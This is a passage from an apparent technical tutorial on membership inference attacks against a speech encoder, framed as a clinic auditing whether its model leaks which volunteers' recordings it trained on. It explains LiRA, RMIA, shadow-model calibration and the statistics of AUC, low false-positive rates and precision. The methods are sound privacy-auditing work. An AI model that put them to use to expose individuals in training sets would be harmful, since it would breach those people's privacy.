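| Average similarity between recordings | One embedding per recording, or similarity scores | Speaker | Matching recordings of one person | Tseng and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |
| Within-speaker and between-speaker features | Embeddings or similarity scores | Speaker | Matching one person's recordings and separating different people | Chen and colleagues |
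| Rank of a description among gibberish | Matching scores for sound and text | Speaker, through a description | Matching sound with text | Cheng and colleagues (2025) |
| Fit and variation of audio generated from a description | Gradients and the description | Speaker, through a description | Matching sound with text | Cheng and colleagues (2025); Cheng and colleagues (2026) |

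## Calibrating the score for each recording with many shadow models

If the auditor applies one threshold to every recording, the scores in the previous section have the same weakness as the loss-threshold attack. Clear, steady speech may score high whether or not the encoder was trained on it.

Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 image classifiers on random subsets of CIFAR-10 to measure how much records differ. For each picture, they compared the losses of classifiers that had trained on it with the losses of those that had not. Some pictures had a high loss when left out and a very low one when included. Others had a low loss either way, so a single loss cut-off for inferring membership cannot suit both kinds.

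Their solution, the *likelihood-ratio attack* (LiRA), uses shadow models to learn which scores are normal for each record. In September 2026, *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* still called it the main benchmark for new attacks.

### The likelihood ratio

LiRA compares two explanations of the target model $f$. Either its training data included the record $x$, or they did not. Training involves chance, so many different models are possible in each case. Let $Q_{\text{in}}$ be the distribution of models trained with $x$, and $Q_{\text{out}}$ the distribution of models trained without it. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the test that finds the most members at a given false-positive rate calls $x$ a member when the ratio

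$$\frac{p(f \mid Q_{\text{in}})}{p(f \mid Q_{\text{out}})}$$

is above a threshold.

Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a whole neural network. Carlini and colleagues therefore replace the model with a single number, its score $s$ on the record:

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(s \mid x \text{ in})}{p(s \mid x \text{ out})}.$$

This loses any evidence that the score does not capture, so the lemma now guarantees only the best use of that score.

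To estimate the two distributions, the attacker trains many shadow models on random halves of a dataset, so that about half of them train on $x$. The scores from these "in" models have a mean $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{in}}$, and those from the "out" models have $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{out}}$. If both groups follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), these four numbers are enough to calculate the ratio:

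$$\ln \Lambda = \ln\frac{\sigma_{\text{out}}}{\sigma_{\text{in}}} + \frac{(s-\mu_{\text{out}})^2}{2\sigma_{\text{out}}^2} - \frac{(s-\mu_{\text{in}})^2}{2\sigma_{\text{in}}^2}.$$

The same shadow models serve every record in the dataset, because each model trains on a different half.

In an invented example, the target model gives two recordings the same score, 1.9, and all the standard deviations are 0.5.

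| Recording | "In" mean | "Out" mean | $\ln \Lambda$ | $\Lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.60 | about 5 |
| B | 2.1 | 2.0 | −0.06 | about 0.94 |

For recording A, the log-likelihood ratio is $(0.9^2 - 0.1^2)/(2 \times 0.5^2) = 1.6$, so its score is about five times as likely if the encoder trained on it as if it didn't. Recording B scores high whether or not the encoder trained on it, so the same score of 1.9 is almost no evidence of membership. A single threshold of 1.5 would have classified both recordings as members.

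The means also show how exposed each recording is, even before the attacker queries the target model. If both standard deviations equal $\sigma$, the probability that a random "in" score is higher than a random "out" score is $\Phi\big((\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}})/(\sigma\sqrt{2})\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 0.92 for A and 0.56 for B.

Carlini and colleagues used a similar measure to find which records leak most. They added 1,000 unusual pictures to the training data. Pictures from a different source were somewhat more exposed than ordinary ones, and those with random labels were far more exposed.

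A difference in spread can also reveal membership. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) isolates the part of the log ratio that depends only on the two variances, which is the first term in the formula above. When the spreads differ, a higher score is not always stronger evidence of membership. Suppose, in another invented example, that training leaves a recording's mean score at 2.0 but reduces the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.2. A score of 1.9 then gives a ratio of about 2.3, while a score of 3.0 gives a ratio close to zero, because "in" models almost never produce scores that far from 2.0.

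### Scores that follow a bell curve

A classifier's confidence in the right answer does not follow a normal distribution. It lies between 0 and 1 and often piles up at one end. Carlini and colleagues convert the confidence $p$ into *log-odds*:

$$\phi(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Converting confidences to log-odds spreads out values near 0 and 1. For example, confidences of 0.99 and 0.999 become 4.6 and 6.9. The conversion makes the normal approximation more accurate. It doesn't change the true likelihood ratio, because each confidence corresponds to exactly one log-odds value.

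In their tests, the number of members that the attack could identify with few false positives varied by orders of magnitude depending on the score, while the AUCs all stayed between 0.68 and 0.72.

### What calibration gained

Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with earlier attacks on two image collections and a collection of Wikipedia text, using 256 shadow models. The table shows the share of members that each attack identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

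| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold for all records | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Shokri and colleagues' attack model | 0.3% | 1.6% | not tested |
| A separate loss threshold for each record | 1.7% | 7.4% | 1.0% |
| LiRA | 8.4% | 27.6% | 1.4% |

The third attack, by Sablayrolles and colleagues, sets each record's threshold near the midpoint between its "in" and "out" means. LiRA identified several times as many members as this attack on the images, but only slightly more on text. LiRA's overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.8%, slightly above the 59.4% of the plain loss threshold.

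The researchers also tested LiRA on CIFAR-10 by adding its parts one at a time. With separate thresholds for each record, the attack identified 1.7% of members. Using log-odds raised this to 1.9%, fitting normal distributions raised it to 5.6%, and submitting 18 mirrored and shifted copies of each picture raised it to 8.4%.

They used 64 shadow models for ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and 256 for the others. Beyond 64 models the gains were small. With fewer than 64, the attack worked better when each record kept its own means but all records shared one "in" variance and one "out" variance. With 1,024 models, sharing the variances only reduced the share of members found from 8.4% to 7.9%.

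### Using only "out" models

The full attack requires shadow models trained on the record in question. An attacker who receives a new record must therefore train new models. Carlini and colleagues offer a cheaper version, *offline LiRA*, whose shadow models never train on the record. It measures how unusual the target's score would be for a non-member:

$$\Lambda_{\text{offline}}(x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu_{\text{out}}}{\sigma_{\text{out}}}\right).$$

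In the invented example, the offline score is 0.96 for recording A and 0.42 for recording B. But the offline version doesn't account for how much training should raise the score. If A's "in" mean were 3.0 instead of 2.0, its offline score would still be 0.96, while the full ratio would fall to 0.45 because A's score of 1.9 would be closer to the "out" mean than to the "in" mean.

In the original tests, offline LiRA found 7.1% of CIFAR-10 members, compared with 8.4% for the full attack. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023) found a much larger difference in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*. They ran Carlini and colleagues' published code on CIFAR-10 and got an AUC of 0.552 for the offline version and 0.720 for the full one. Brännvall (2026), in *Exponential-Family Membership Inference*, replaces the missing "in" distribution with an estimate based on other records. With 64 shadow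 models, this method beat offline LiRA on 10 of 12 combinations of dataset and model.

An outsider may have to accept these limits, but the clinic can run the full attack because it has every recording it wants to test.

### Adapting the attack to embeddings

The likelihood ratio does not require a classifier. In *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024) apply it to all of a model's confidences, to its confidence in the right answer alone, or to a set of likely labels. For a speech encoder, the auditor can use any single number from the previous section, such as the average similarity between altered copies of a recording. The alterations should be the same for every encoder, so that they don't add random variation.

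The auditor could also use the output of an attack model that combines many measurements as the score, after converting it to log-odds. The auditor would have to train this attack model on shadow encoders that are not used for calibration. Otherwise, it would separate the calibration encoders' "in" and "out" scores too well, and the fitted distributions would not suit the target.

The auditor should check the distribution of any score before fitting bell curves to it. Cosine similarities often crowd together just below 1. For a similarity $r$, the transformation $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$ spreads them out, much as log-odds do for confidences. A few scores per recording won't reveal the shape of a distribution, so the auditor can subtract each group's mean from its scores, pool the results across recordings, and look for skew, multiple peaks or extreme values.

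Some departure from a normal distribution may be harmless. Brännvall tested the log-odds of image classifiers, with about 128 "in" and 128 "out" scores for each picture. On one CIFAR-10 model, about 6% of pictures failed a normality test, close to the 5% expected by chance if the scores were normal. On a CIFAR-100 model, 74% of the "in" distributions failed. Attacks that assume normal distributions still did best when there were enough shadow models. These results are for classifiers, so the auditor should also check that calibration improves the attack on a held-out shadow encoder.

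### Sixty-four shadow encoders for the clinic

The earlier shadow encoders trained on a second pool of volunteers, so the invented clinic can't use them to learn how an encoder scores the clinic's own recordings after training on them. For LiRA, the clinic therefore fine-tunes 64 new shadow encoders on recordings from the original 400 volunteers. For each encoder, it follows its own selection rule, choosing 200 volunteers at random and then 5 of each volunteer's 10 recordings.

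For any recording, half of the encoders train on its speaker, and half of those train on the recording itself. On average, this gives 16 encoders that trained on the recording, 16 that trained only on other recordings of the speaker, and 32 that trained on no recordings of the speaker. The auditor compares different groups depending on the question.

| Question | "In" scores | "Out" scores |
|---|---|---|
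| Did the encoder train on this recording, if it trained on the speaker? | 16 with the recording | 16 with only the speaker's other recordings |
| Did it train on this speaker, if the attacker has an unused recording? | 16 with only the speaker's other recordings | 32 with neither |
| Did it train on this speaker, if the attacker has a training recording? | 16 with the recording | 32 with neither |

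The recording-level test should not compare the 16 encoders that trained on the recording with all 48 others. If encoders respond differently to the voices of speakers they trained on, the 48 "out" scores will have two peaks, and a single bell curve will fit them badly. The ratio would also include speaker-level leakage.

Sixteen scores give only a rough estimate of a mean. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two such means has a standard error of about 0.18. That is small enough for recording A, where the difference is 1.0, but not for recording B, where it is 0.1. Estimates of the standard deviation are also rough, so the clinic should follow Carlini and colleagues' advice for small numbers of models and keep separate means for each recording but share one variance across all recordings within each of the three groups.

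Speaker-level scores that combine several recordings need a different design. Suppose the attacker has five unused recordings of one person. When a shadow encoder trains on that person, it leaves out exactly those five only once in 252 random draws, so 64 encoders would almost never provide a suitable "in" score. The clinic can instead set aside the same five test recordings of each volunteer in every draw and choose only the speakers at random. Each speaker then has, on average, 32 "in" encoders and 32 "out" encoders.

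### RMIA: calibration with fewer shadow models

An auditor may not be able to afford 64 training runs. Zarifzadeh and colleagues designed the *robust membership inference attack* (RMIA) to work with very few shadow models. For a classifier, it divides the target model's confidence in the right answer by the average confidence of the shadow models:

$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{\bar{p}_{\text{shadow}}(x)}.$$

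It then makes the same calculation for many other records $z$ from the population, none of which the target trained on. The membership score of $x$ is the share of these records for which

$$\frac{r(x)}{r(z)} \geq \gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant of at least 1.

As an invented example, suppose the target model is 90% confident about a record and the shadow models average 60%, which gives a ratio of 1.5. If that is higher than the ratios of 97% of the population records, the membership score at $\gamma = 1$ is 0.97. A threshold of 0.97 should then wrongly flag about 3% of non-members.

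The version of RMIA that needs less compute uses only "out" models and scales up their average confidence to allow for the missing "in" models. The table shows the AUCs that Zarifzadeh and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10.

| Shadow models | Offline LiRA | Full LiRA | Offline RMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.532 | not possible | 0.686 |
| 2 | 0.544 | 0.640 | 0.701 |
| 4 | 0.546 | 0.670 | 0.710 |

With 254 shadow models, full LiRA reached 0.720 and full RMIA 0.723, so RMIA's advantage in AUC almost disappeared.

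RMIA compares every record with the same population, so a record with a higher ratio $r(x)$ can never receive a lower membership score than a record with a lower one. When the attacker submits each record only once, the comparison helps to set a threshold but can't improve the ranking, so it can't raise the AUC. Zarifzadeh and colleagues nevertheless attribute much of RMIA's strength to this comparison.

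Brännvall gives a more convincing reason for RMIA's advantage with few shadow models. He shows that RMIA and LiRA belong to the same family of attacks but differ in how much they estimate for each record. RMIA needs only one average, while LiRA needs two means and two variances. In his tests, the simpler attacks generally identified more members at low false-positive rates with 8 shadow models, and the more complex ones did so with 254. The order changed at about 32 to 64 models.

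For the clinic, 64 encoders divided into three groups are close to that boundary, which is another reason to keep separate means but share the variances. With only four encoders, the auditor could subtract each recording's average shadow score from its target score and rank the recordings by the difference. This is the simplest attack in Brännvall's family of attacks, and it works with similarities as well as confidences.

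### Strong attacks on language models

Calibration cannot reveal that a recording was in the training set if training on it left no trace in the model. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested whether earlier attacks on language models had failed because they were too weak. They trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, and used 128 shadow models for each of their main LiRA attacks.

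In typical training, where a model sees each text once and larger models are trained on more text, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699. More shadow models would probably not have raised it much, because doubling them from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2% in a test on a model with 140 million parameters.

Repeating the training data mattered far more. The researchers trained a model of the same size on about 524,000 texts and attacked it after each pass through the data. The AUC was 0.604 after one pass, 0.864 after two, 0.944 after three and close to 1 after 13. With about 7 million texts, the AUC reached only 0.797 after ten passes.

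A speech encoder may behave differently, but these results suggest that the clinic should pay particular attention to fine-tuning. Its 1,000 recordings are a tiny dataset, and the encoder may train on each one many times.

Hayes and colleagues also compared the two attacks on the 140-million-parameter model. With four shadow models, RMIA had an AUC of 0.643 and LiRA 0.594. With 64, LiRA led by 0.678 to 0.658. The model's loss also worked much better as a score than its *logits*, the raw outputs before conversion to probabilities (0.678 against 0.576). An auditor should therefore not assume that a score suited to one kind of model will suit another.

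### LiRA under more realistic conditions

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (March 2026), Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues argued that earlier tests had overstated LiRA's strength. They trained 256 models for each setup and used each in turn as the target, with the others as its shadow models. They compared the original training recipe with one that had stronger *regularisation*, meaning measures that reduce overfitting, such as more varied image alterations. A third setup combined regularisation with a network already trained on ImageNet.

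The table shows their results on CIFAR-10. The loss ratio is the average loss on new pictures divided by the average loss on training pictures. The last two columns show the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Training | Accuracy on new pictures | Loss ratio | AUC, full LiRA | Members found, full LiRA | Members found, offline LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 93.6% | 71 | 0.765 | 10.3% | 3.3% |
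| Regularised | 94.1% | 1.9 | 0.658 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Regularised and pretrained | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.566 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The models that leaked less were also slightly more accurate. Using the same variances for all pictures raised the share of members found on the regularised models from 2.7% to 3.5%, even with 256 shadow models. Separate variances for each picture may therefore be unreliable when members and non-members have similar scores.

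These figures still favour the attacker, because the thresholds came from the target's own labelled scores. An outsider would have to set the threshold using shadow models. Jebreel and colleagues took the median of the shadow models' thresholds, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.001%. On the regularised models, the actual rate averaged 0.033% and varied widely between targets.

They then calculated the attack's precision when only a small share of the candidates are members, which makes false positives matter more. On the regularised models, precision averaged 91% when one candidate in ten was a member and 67% when one in a hundred was. With pretraining, these figures fell to 71% and 49%. The models trained with the original recipe remained easy to attack, with 95% precision even when only one candidate in a hundred was a member.

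The attack also flagged different pictures when only the experiment's random seeds changed. Over 12 full runs, it flagged 4,833 pictures at least once but only 367 every time. The ranking of all pictures by vulnerability was more stable, with an average correlation of 0.83 between runs. For the clinic, a list of exposed patients from one set of shadow encoders would be unreliable, but a broad ranking could still show which kinds of recordings are most at risk.

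The clinic's encoder most resembles the pretrained models, which leaked least. But those models trained on about 25,000 pictures for only five passes, and the clinic has just 1,000 recordings. Before training 64 shadow encoders, the clinic can calculate its encoder's loss ratio from the training and held-back recordings. Across 41 setups, Jebreel and colleagues found that LiRA identified more members when this ratio was higher, and far fewer when it was below 2.

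## Reading the attack AUC against chance

In the invented audit, the recording-level attack had an AUC of 0.62. The clinic's 1,000 member recordings and 1,000 non-member recordings form a million pairs, and the member scored higher in 620,000 of them. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, point out that the AUC has this meaning whatever the shape of the two groups' score distributions.

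The table translates several AUCs into other measures. The last two columns assume that both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread.

| AUC | Pairs ranked correctly, out of 100 | Best accuracy with equal groups | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 0.55 | 55 | 54% | 1.6% |
| 0.60 | 60 | 57% | 2.5% |
| 0.70 | 70 | 64% | 5.7% |
| 0.95 | 95 | 88% | 50% |

At an AUC of 0.55, the attack correctly ranks 55 of every 100 pairs of a member and a non-member, only five more than random guessing would. At 0.70 it still ranks 30 incorrectly, and at 0.95 it ranks five incorrectly.

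An AUC of 0.70 means that, given a random member and a random non-member, the attack scores the member higher 70% of the time. It does not mean that the attack exposes 70% of the patients or that 70% of its guesses are right. Ranking a pair is easier than judging one person, because exactly one of the two is a member. The outsider who asks about a celebrity has only one voice, which may or may not belong to a member.

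### How far chance alone can move the AUC

A worthless score rarely gives an AUC of exactly 0.5. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for the standard error, which measures how much the AUC typically varies from one sample to another. For $m$ members, $n$ non-members and a true AUC of $\theta$, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta) + (m-1)(Q_1-\theta^2) + (n-1)(Q_2-\theta^2)}{mn}} .$$

Here $Q_1$ is the chance that two random members both score higher than one random non-member, and $Q_2$ is the chance that one random member scores higher than two random non-members. If membership makes no difference and there are no ties, any of the three scores is equally likely to be the lowest or the highest. Both chances are then 1/3, and with $\theta = 1/2$ the formula becomes

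$$\text{SE}_{\text{chance}} = \sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12mn}} .$$

About 95% of worthless scores give an AUC within 1.96 standard errors of 0.5.

| Members | Non-members | Standard error | 95% range around 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.092 | ±0.18 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.029 | ±0.057 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.013 | ±0.025 |

An AUC of 0.65 is therefore unremarkable with 20 speakers in each group, but very unlikely to be chance with 200. Adding only non-members helps little, because with 20 members the chance range never narrows below about ±0.13.

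All four AUCs that Dong and colleagues measured on SPGISpeech and Clotho are within the chance range for their smallest groups, 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. For their largest groups, 2,500 of each, the range would be 0.5 ± 0.016, and two of the AUCs (0.519 and 0.524) would be just outside it.

The formula accounts for random variation in the choice of test recordings, but not in training. Jebreel and colleagues ran full LiRA on their 256 regularised CIFAR-10 classifiers, all trained with the same recipe, and the AUCs had a standard deviation of 0.013. Sampling alone would have produced a standard deviation of only about 0.003, since each test had about 25,000 members and as many non-members. If the clinic retrains its encoder, the new version could leak noticeably more or less. The auditor can estimate this variation by treating each shadow encoder as the target in turn.

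### Values below 0.5

An AUC below 0.5 means that non-members tend to score higher than members. A value just below 0.5 is most likely due to noise, since a score unrelated to membership gives an AUC below 0.5 about half the time.

An AUC far below 0.5 may come from a reversed score. For example, the auditor may have assumed that members' frames lie further apart, when the encoder's training pulls them together. It may also come from shadow encoders whose recipe differs from the target's, because the attack model may then learn a pattern that is reversed in the target.

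The evaluation method can also push the AUC down. *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies* found this effect when a classifier is trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest, and the scores from several such splits are pooled. Suppose the clinic's auditor trains an attack model on every speaker except one, scores that speaker, and repeats this for every speaker. When the left-out speaker is a member, the training data contain one fewer member than when the left-out speaker is a non-member. An attack model that has learned only how common members are will therefore give members slightly lower scores, so every member ranks below every non-member and the AUC is 0. The auditor can avoid this by keeping the same balance of members and non-members in every training group, or by calculating an AUC within each test group and averaging the results.

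An auditor who gets an AUC of 0.42 must not then reverse the score and report 0.58. For a similar problem in forecasting, *Predicting malaria outbreaks from sea surface temperature variability* allows a reversal only if the training data justify it, without knowledge of the test results. An auditor who always reports the better direction can never get an AUC below 0.5. With 20 speakers in each group, a score unrelated to membership would then have an average AUC of 0.57, and false alarms would be twice as common.

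The auditor should instead set the score's direction using the shadow encoders. If the target's AUC is still far below 0.5, the result needs an explanation. With 200 speakers in each group, an AUC of 0.35 is about five standard errors below chance, so the encoder may well treat members differently in a way an attacker could learn. The auditor can test the reversed score on a newly trained encoder or on speakers who weren't used to find the reversal.

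Choosing the best of several scores causes a similar error. If an auditor tries ten unrelated, worthless scores on 200 speakers per group, the highest AUC will average about 0.544. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) reports the best score for each test, but describes the result as what an attacker could have learned with hindsight. For an ordinary audit, the auditor should use the shadow encoders to choose one score, then run only that score on the target.

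### When several recordings come from one speaker

The standard error formula assumes independent scores. But five recordings of one person share a voice and often a microphone, so their scores tend to be high or low together.

Suppose the clinic's speaker-level test scores each recording separately, with five recordings from each of 200 members and 200 non-members. If the ranks of two recordings by the same person have a correlation of 0.5, each group's 1,000 recordings carry as much information as $1{,}000/(1 + 4 \times 0.5) \approx 333$ independent ones. The chance range is then about ±0.044 instead of ±0.025. If all five recordings of a person had the same score, the range would be ±0.057, the same as for 200 speakers per group with one recording each. The simplest remedy is to give each speaker one score and use the number of speakers as the sample size.

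*Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation of the area under the ROC* (Pang, Ju and colleagues, 2023) tested the usual calculation on simulated blood tests from 100 animals, with six samples each. When all six samples from an animal had the same infection status and animals differed substantially, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true AUC only 55% to 75% of the time. Intervals that treated each animal as a unit contained it about 94% of the time.

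Their method, the *cluster bootstrap*, works on speakers as follows.

1. Draw 200 member speakers at random from the 200 in the test, allowing repeats, and do the same for the non-members.
2. Include all the test recordings of each speaker drawn, as many times as that speaker was drawn.
3. Calculate the AUC.
4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times, and use the middle 95% of the AUCs as the confidence interval.

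In the clinic's recording-level test, members and non-members come from the same 200 speakers. The auditor therefore draws 200 speakers from one list and keeps all ten of each speaker's recordings, with their original labels.

Here the simple formula can instead make the chance range too wide. Each speaker contributes five members and five non-members, so a voice that always scores high raises both groups equally. If half of the variation in ranks comes from differences between speakers, the chance range is only about ±0.018.

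A *permutation test* accounts for all this by repeating the random assignment of membership labels while keeping the scores fixed.

```
observed = AUC(scores, true_labels)
count = 0

repeat 9,999 times:
    labels = assign membership again by the clinic's own rule
    if AUC(scores, labels) >= observed:
        count = count + 1

p_value = (1 + count) / 10,000
```

The p-value estimates how often an attack with no information would do at least this well. The auditor has to assign the new labels by the same rule the clinic used before training. If the clinic paired similar volunteers and picked one from each pair, the auditor swaps labels only within pairs. If it picked one of two recordings from each visit, the auditor swaps labels only within visits. Shuffling labels freely across all the recordings would simulate a different experiment from the one the clinic ran.

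The scores can stay fixed across shuffles only if the attack never used the target's membership labels. If the auditor trained the attack model on those labels, the auditor has to retrain it for each shuffle. *Spectral and Directed Connectivity EEG Markers for Classifying Alzheimer’s Disease, Frontotemporal Dementia*, which classifies patients by their brain signals, repeated the entire procedure, including the choice of measurements and settings, for each of 1,000 shuffles.

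### No evidence of a leak, or evidence of no large leak

Suppose the clinic's speaker-level attack has an AUC of 0.54 on 200 members and 200 non-members. This is within the chance range, so the auditor cannot conclude that the encoder leaks. But the 95% confidence interval is about 0.48 to 0.60, so the data fit both an encoder that leaks nothing about speakers and one with a true AUC of 0.59.

If the clinic wants to show that the AUC is low, it needs to set a limit before the test. If the limit is 0.55, the auditor checks whether the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is below it. In this example the upper end is 0.587, so the clinic has not shown that the AUC is below 0.55.

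A small audit will often fail to show that an encoder is safe even when it is. If the true AUC is 0.5, an audit with the clinic's 400 volunteers gives the encoder only about an even chance of passing. Raising that chance to 80% would take more than 400 speakers in each group.

A very large audit can detect a leak that is real but small on average. With 20,000 independent recordings in each group, an AUC of 0.51 is more than three standard errors above chance, yet clearly below 0.55. In every case, the upper limit on the AUC applies only to the attack that the auditor ran, since a stronger one might do better.

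### How an average hides victims

Even a small leak on average can be a complete loss of privacy for some people. Suppose an attack ranks a share $p$ of the members above every non-member and ranks everyone else at random. Those members win all their pairs, and the others win half of theirs:

$$\text{AUC} = p + \frac{1-p}{2} = 0.5 + \frac{p}{2} .$$

If the attack identifies 1% of the members with certainty and does no better than chance on the rest, the AUC is 0.505. In the clinic's speaker-level test, that would be two of the 200 training speakers, and the AUC would be indistinguishable from chance. The attack would have to identify 23 of them with certainty for the expected AUC to fall outside the chance range. An attack could expose one member in ten and still meet an AUC limit of 0.55.

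Carlini and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary attacks that are right equally often. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses about the rest. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given user, which makes it useless in practice. They say that an attack that confidently identifies 0.1% of members has an AUC of about 0.51. The formula above gives only 0.5005, which strengthens their case.

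Two attacks can also have the same, clearly raised AUC and pose very different risks. In this comparison both have an AUC of 0.60.

| How the attack works | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Bell-curve scores with equal spread, slightly higher for members | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| 20% of members identified with certainty, the rest ranked at random | 20.8% | 20.1% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, each attack wrongly flags about two of the clinic's 200 non-member speakers. The attack with bell-curve scores finds about five members, and the other finds about 42.

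Real attacks show the same pattern. On the regularised classifiers of Jebreel and colleagues, a version of offline LiRA that shares one variance across all pictures had an average AUC of 0.490, but it found 1.5% of the members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 15 times as many as guessing would. On classifiers trained with the original recipe, a single threshold for all pictures had a higher AUC than ordinary offline LiRA (0.600 against 0.556). At the same false-positive rate, however, the single threshold found 0.1% of the members, no better than guessing, while offline LiRA found 3.3%.

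### True positives at low false-positive rates

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, because an attacker who wants to expose someone needs confident answers. The AUC mostly reflects performance at high false-positive rates, where positive answers are too unreliable to trust. For random guessing, three quarters of the area under the ROC curve comes from false-positive rates above 50%. Carlini and colleagues' loss-threshold attack on CIFAR-10 did no better than chance at any false-positive rate below 20%.

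They also recommend plotting the whole ROC curve with logarithmic scales on both axes. On a plot with linear scales, the region below an FPR of 0.1% takes up a thousandth of the width and is too narrow to see. On a logarithmic plot, the step from 0.1% to 1% is as wide as the step from 10% to 100%.

This recommendation has changed how researchers report attacks. *LeakBoost* (2026) reports the TPR at low FPR as a main result and the ordinary AUC as a supplement. It also reports a *partial AUC*, the area under only the low-FPR part of the curve, which depends less on a single threshold.

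The TPR at a low FPR is still an average over members. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, imagine a model that reveals only whether one particular person was in the training data. Adding more people to the test can make the measured TPR arbitrarily small, even though that person has no privacy.

They then measured the risk to individual CIFAR-10 pictures using 20,000 trained models. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA detected about 4% of members overall, but it detected the most vulnerable picture 99.9% of the time when that picture was in the training data. The overall false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the attack flags, while the rate for a single picture is the share of models trained without it for which the attack flags it. The clinic cannot measure such a low rate for one patient, because only about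 32 of its 64 shadow encoders leave any given patient out.

### How many non-members a low rate needs

The clinic has 200 non-member speakers, so a single false alarm gives a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the lowest it can observe above zero. With 1,000 non-member recordings, the lowest is 0.1%. Estimates this low are very uncertain. If the attack flags one of the 1,000 recordings, the true rate could be as high as 0.47%, at 95% confidence.

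Even if the attack flags none of $n$ independent non-members, this shows only that the true false-positive rate is below about $3/n$, again at 95% confidence. The clinic would need about 300 non-members to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. These figures come from the Clopper–Pearson method, which calculates exact limits for a proportion. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) uses this method and sets its thresholds on separate calibration runs, so that no threshold is tested on the data used to set it.

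The auditor should also compare how many members and non-members the attack flags. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), which discusses re-identification tests, calculates that if an attack flags one of 1,000 non-members, it must flag at least seven members for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Even if the attack finds every exposed person, a test of this size can reliably detect only a leak that exposes at least about 1.2% of members. The calculation assumes independent records and a threshold fixed in advance.

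When an attack flags nobody, the auditor should report an upper limit on the leak instead of claiming there is none. If the attack flags none of 1,000 independent members, the share of members it can identify at that threshold is probably below 0.3%. The limit would be weaker for the clinic's recording-level test because its 1,000 recordings come from only 200 people.

### How likely a flagged person is to be a member

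An attacker usually cares about precision, the share of flagged people who really are members. This depends on the *prior* $\pi$, the share of members among the people the attacker might ask about:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}} .$$

If half of the candidates are members, an attack with a TPR of 20% and an FPR of 1% has a precision of 95%, meaning that 95% of the people it flags are members. If only 100 of 10,000 candidates are members, the same attack flags 20 members and 99 non-members, so its precision is 17%.

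*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) objects that reporting the TPR at a low FPR overlooks this effect, since the people in a training set are usually a small part of the population. In the example, the attack would need an FPR of about 0.01% to reach 95% precision when 1% of candidates are members. To confirm that rate, an auditor would need to test about 28,000 non-members without a false alarm.

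Precision can be poor even when half of the candidates are members. On pretrained traffic-sign classifiers, for which full LiRA had an AUC of 0.517, Jebreel and colleagues measured an average precision of 57% in that case and 26% when 1% of the candidates were members. The threshold came from shadow models, and the actual FPR averaged 0.037%, about the same as the TPR.

The clinic's test has equal numbers of members and non-members by design, so the attack's precision on it would be higher than most outsiders could achieve. An outsider who knows that the celebrity was one of the 400 volunteers starts at even odds, but one with only a vague suspicion might start at 1%. The clinic should calculate the precision for both. An attack with low precision can still do harm, because a result that raises the probability from 1% to 17% could lead a journalist to investigate.

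### What the AUC is still good for

The AUC uses every score and needs no threshold, so it can reveal a weak, widespread leak that the TPR at low FPR would miss. Suppose an attack on the clinic's 200 members and 200 non-members has the bell-curve scores described above and an AUC of 0.60, which is more than three standard errors above chance. At an FPR of 1%, the attack flags about five members and two non-members, a difference that could easily be luck.

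If the attack instead identifies ten members with certainty and ranks the rest at random, the AUC is 0.525, well within the range expected by chance. But at the same false-positive rate, it flags about 12 members and two non-members, which is unlikely to be luck. The auditor should therefore plan to report both measures and account for running two tests.

The AUC is also useful for comparing the target with a blind baseline, a control encoder or an earlier version of the same encoder. Unlike precision, it does not depend on the prior. The table shows how to interpret the combinations an auditor is most likely to see.

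| Result | Reading | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| AUC near 0.5 with a wide confidence interval | The test has shown neither a leak nor the absence of a large one | Test more speakers |
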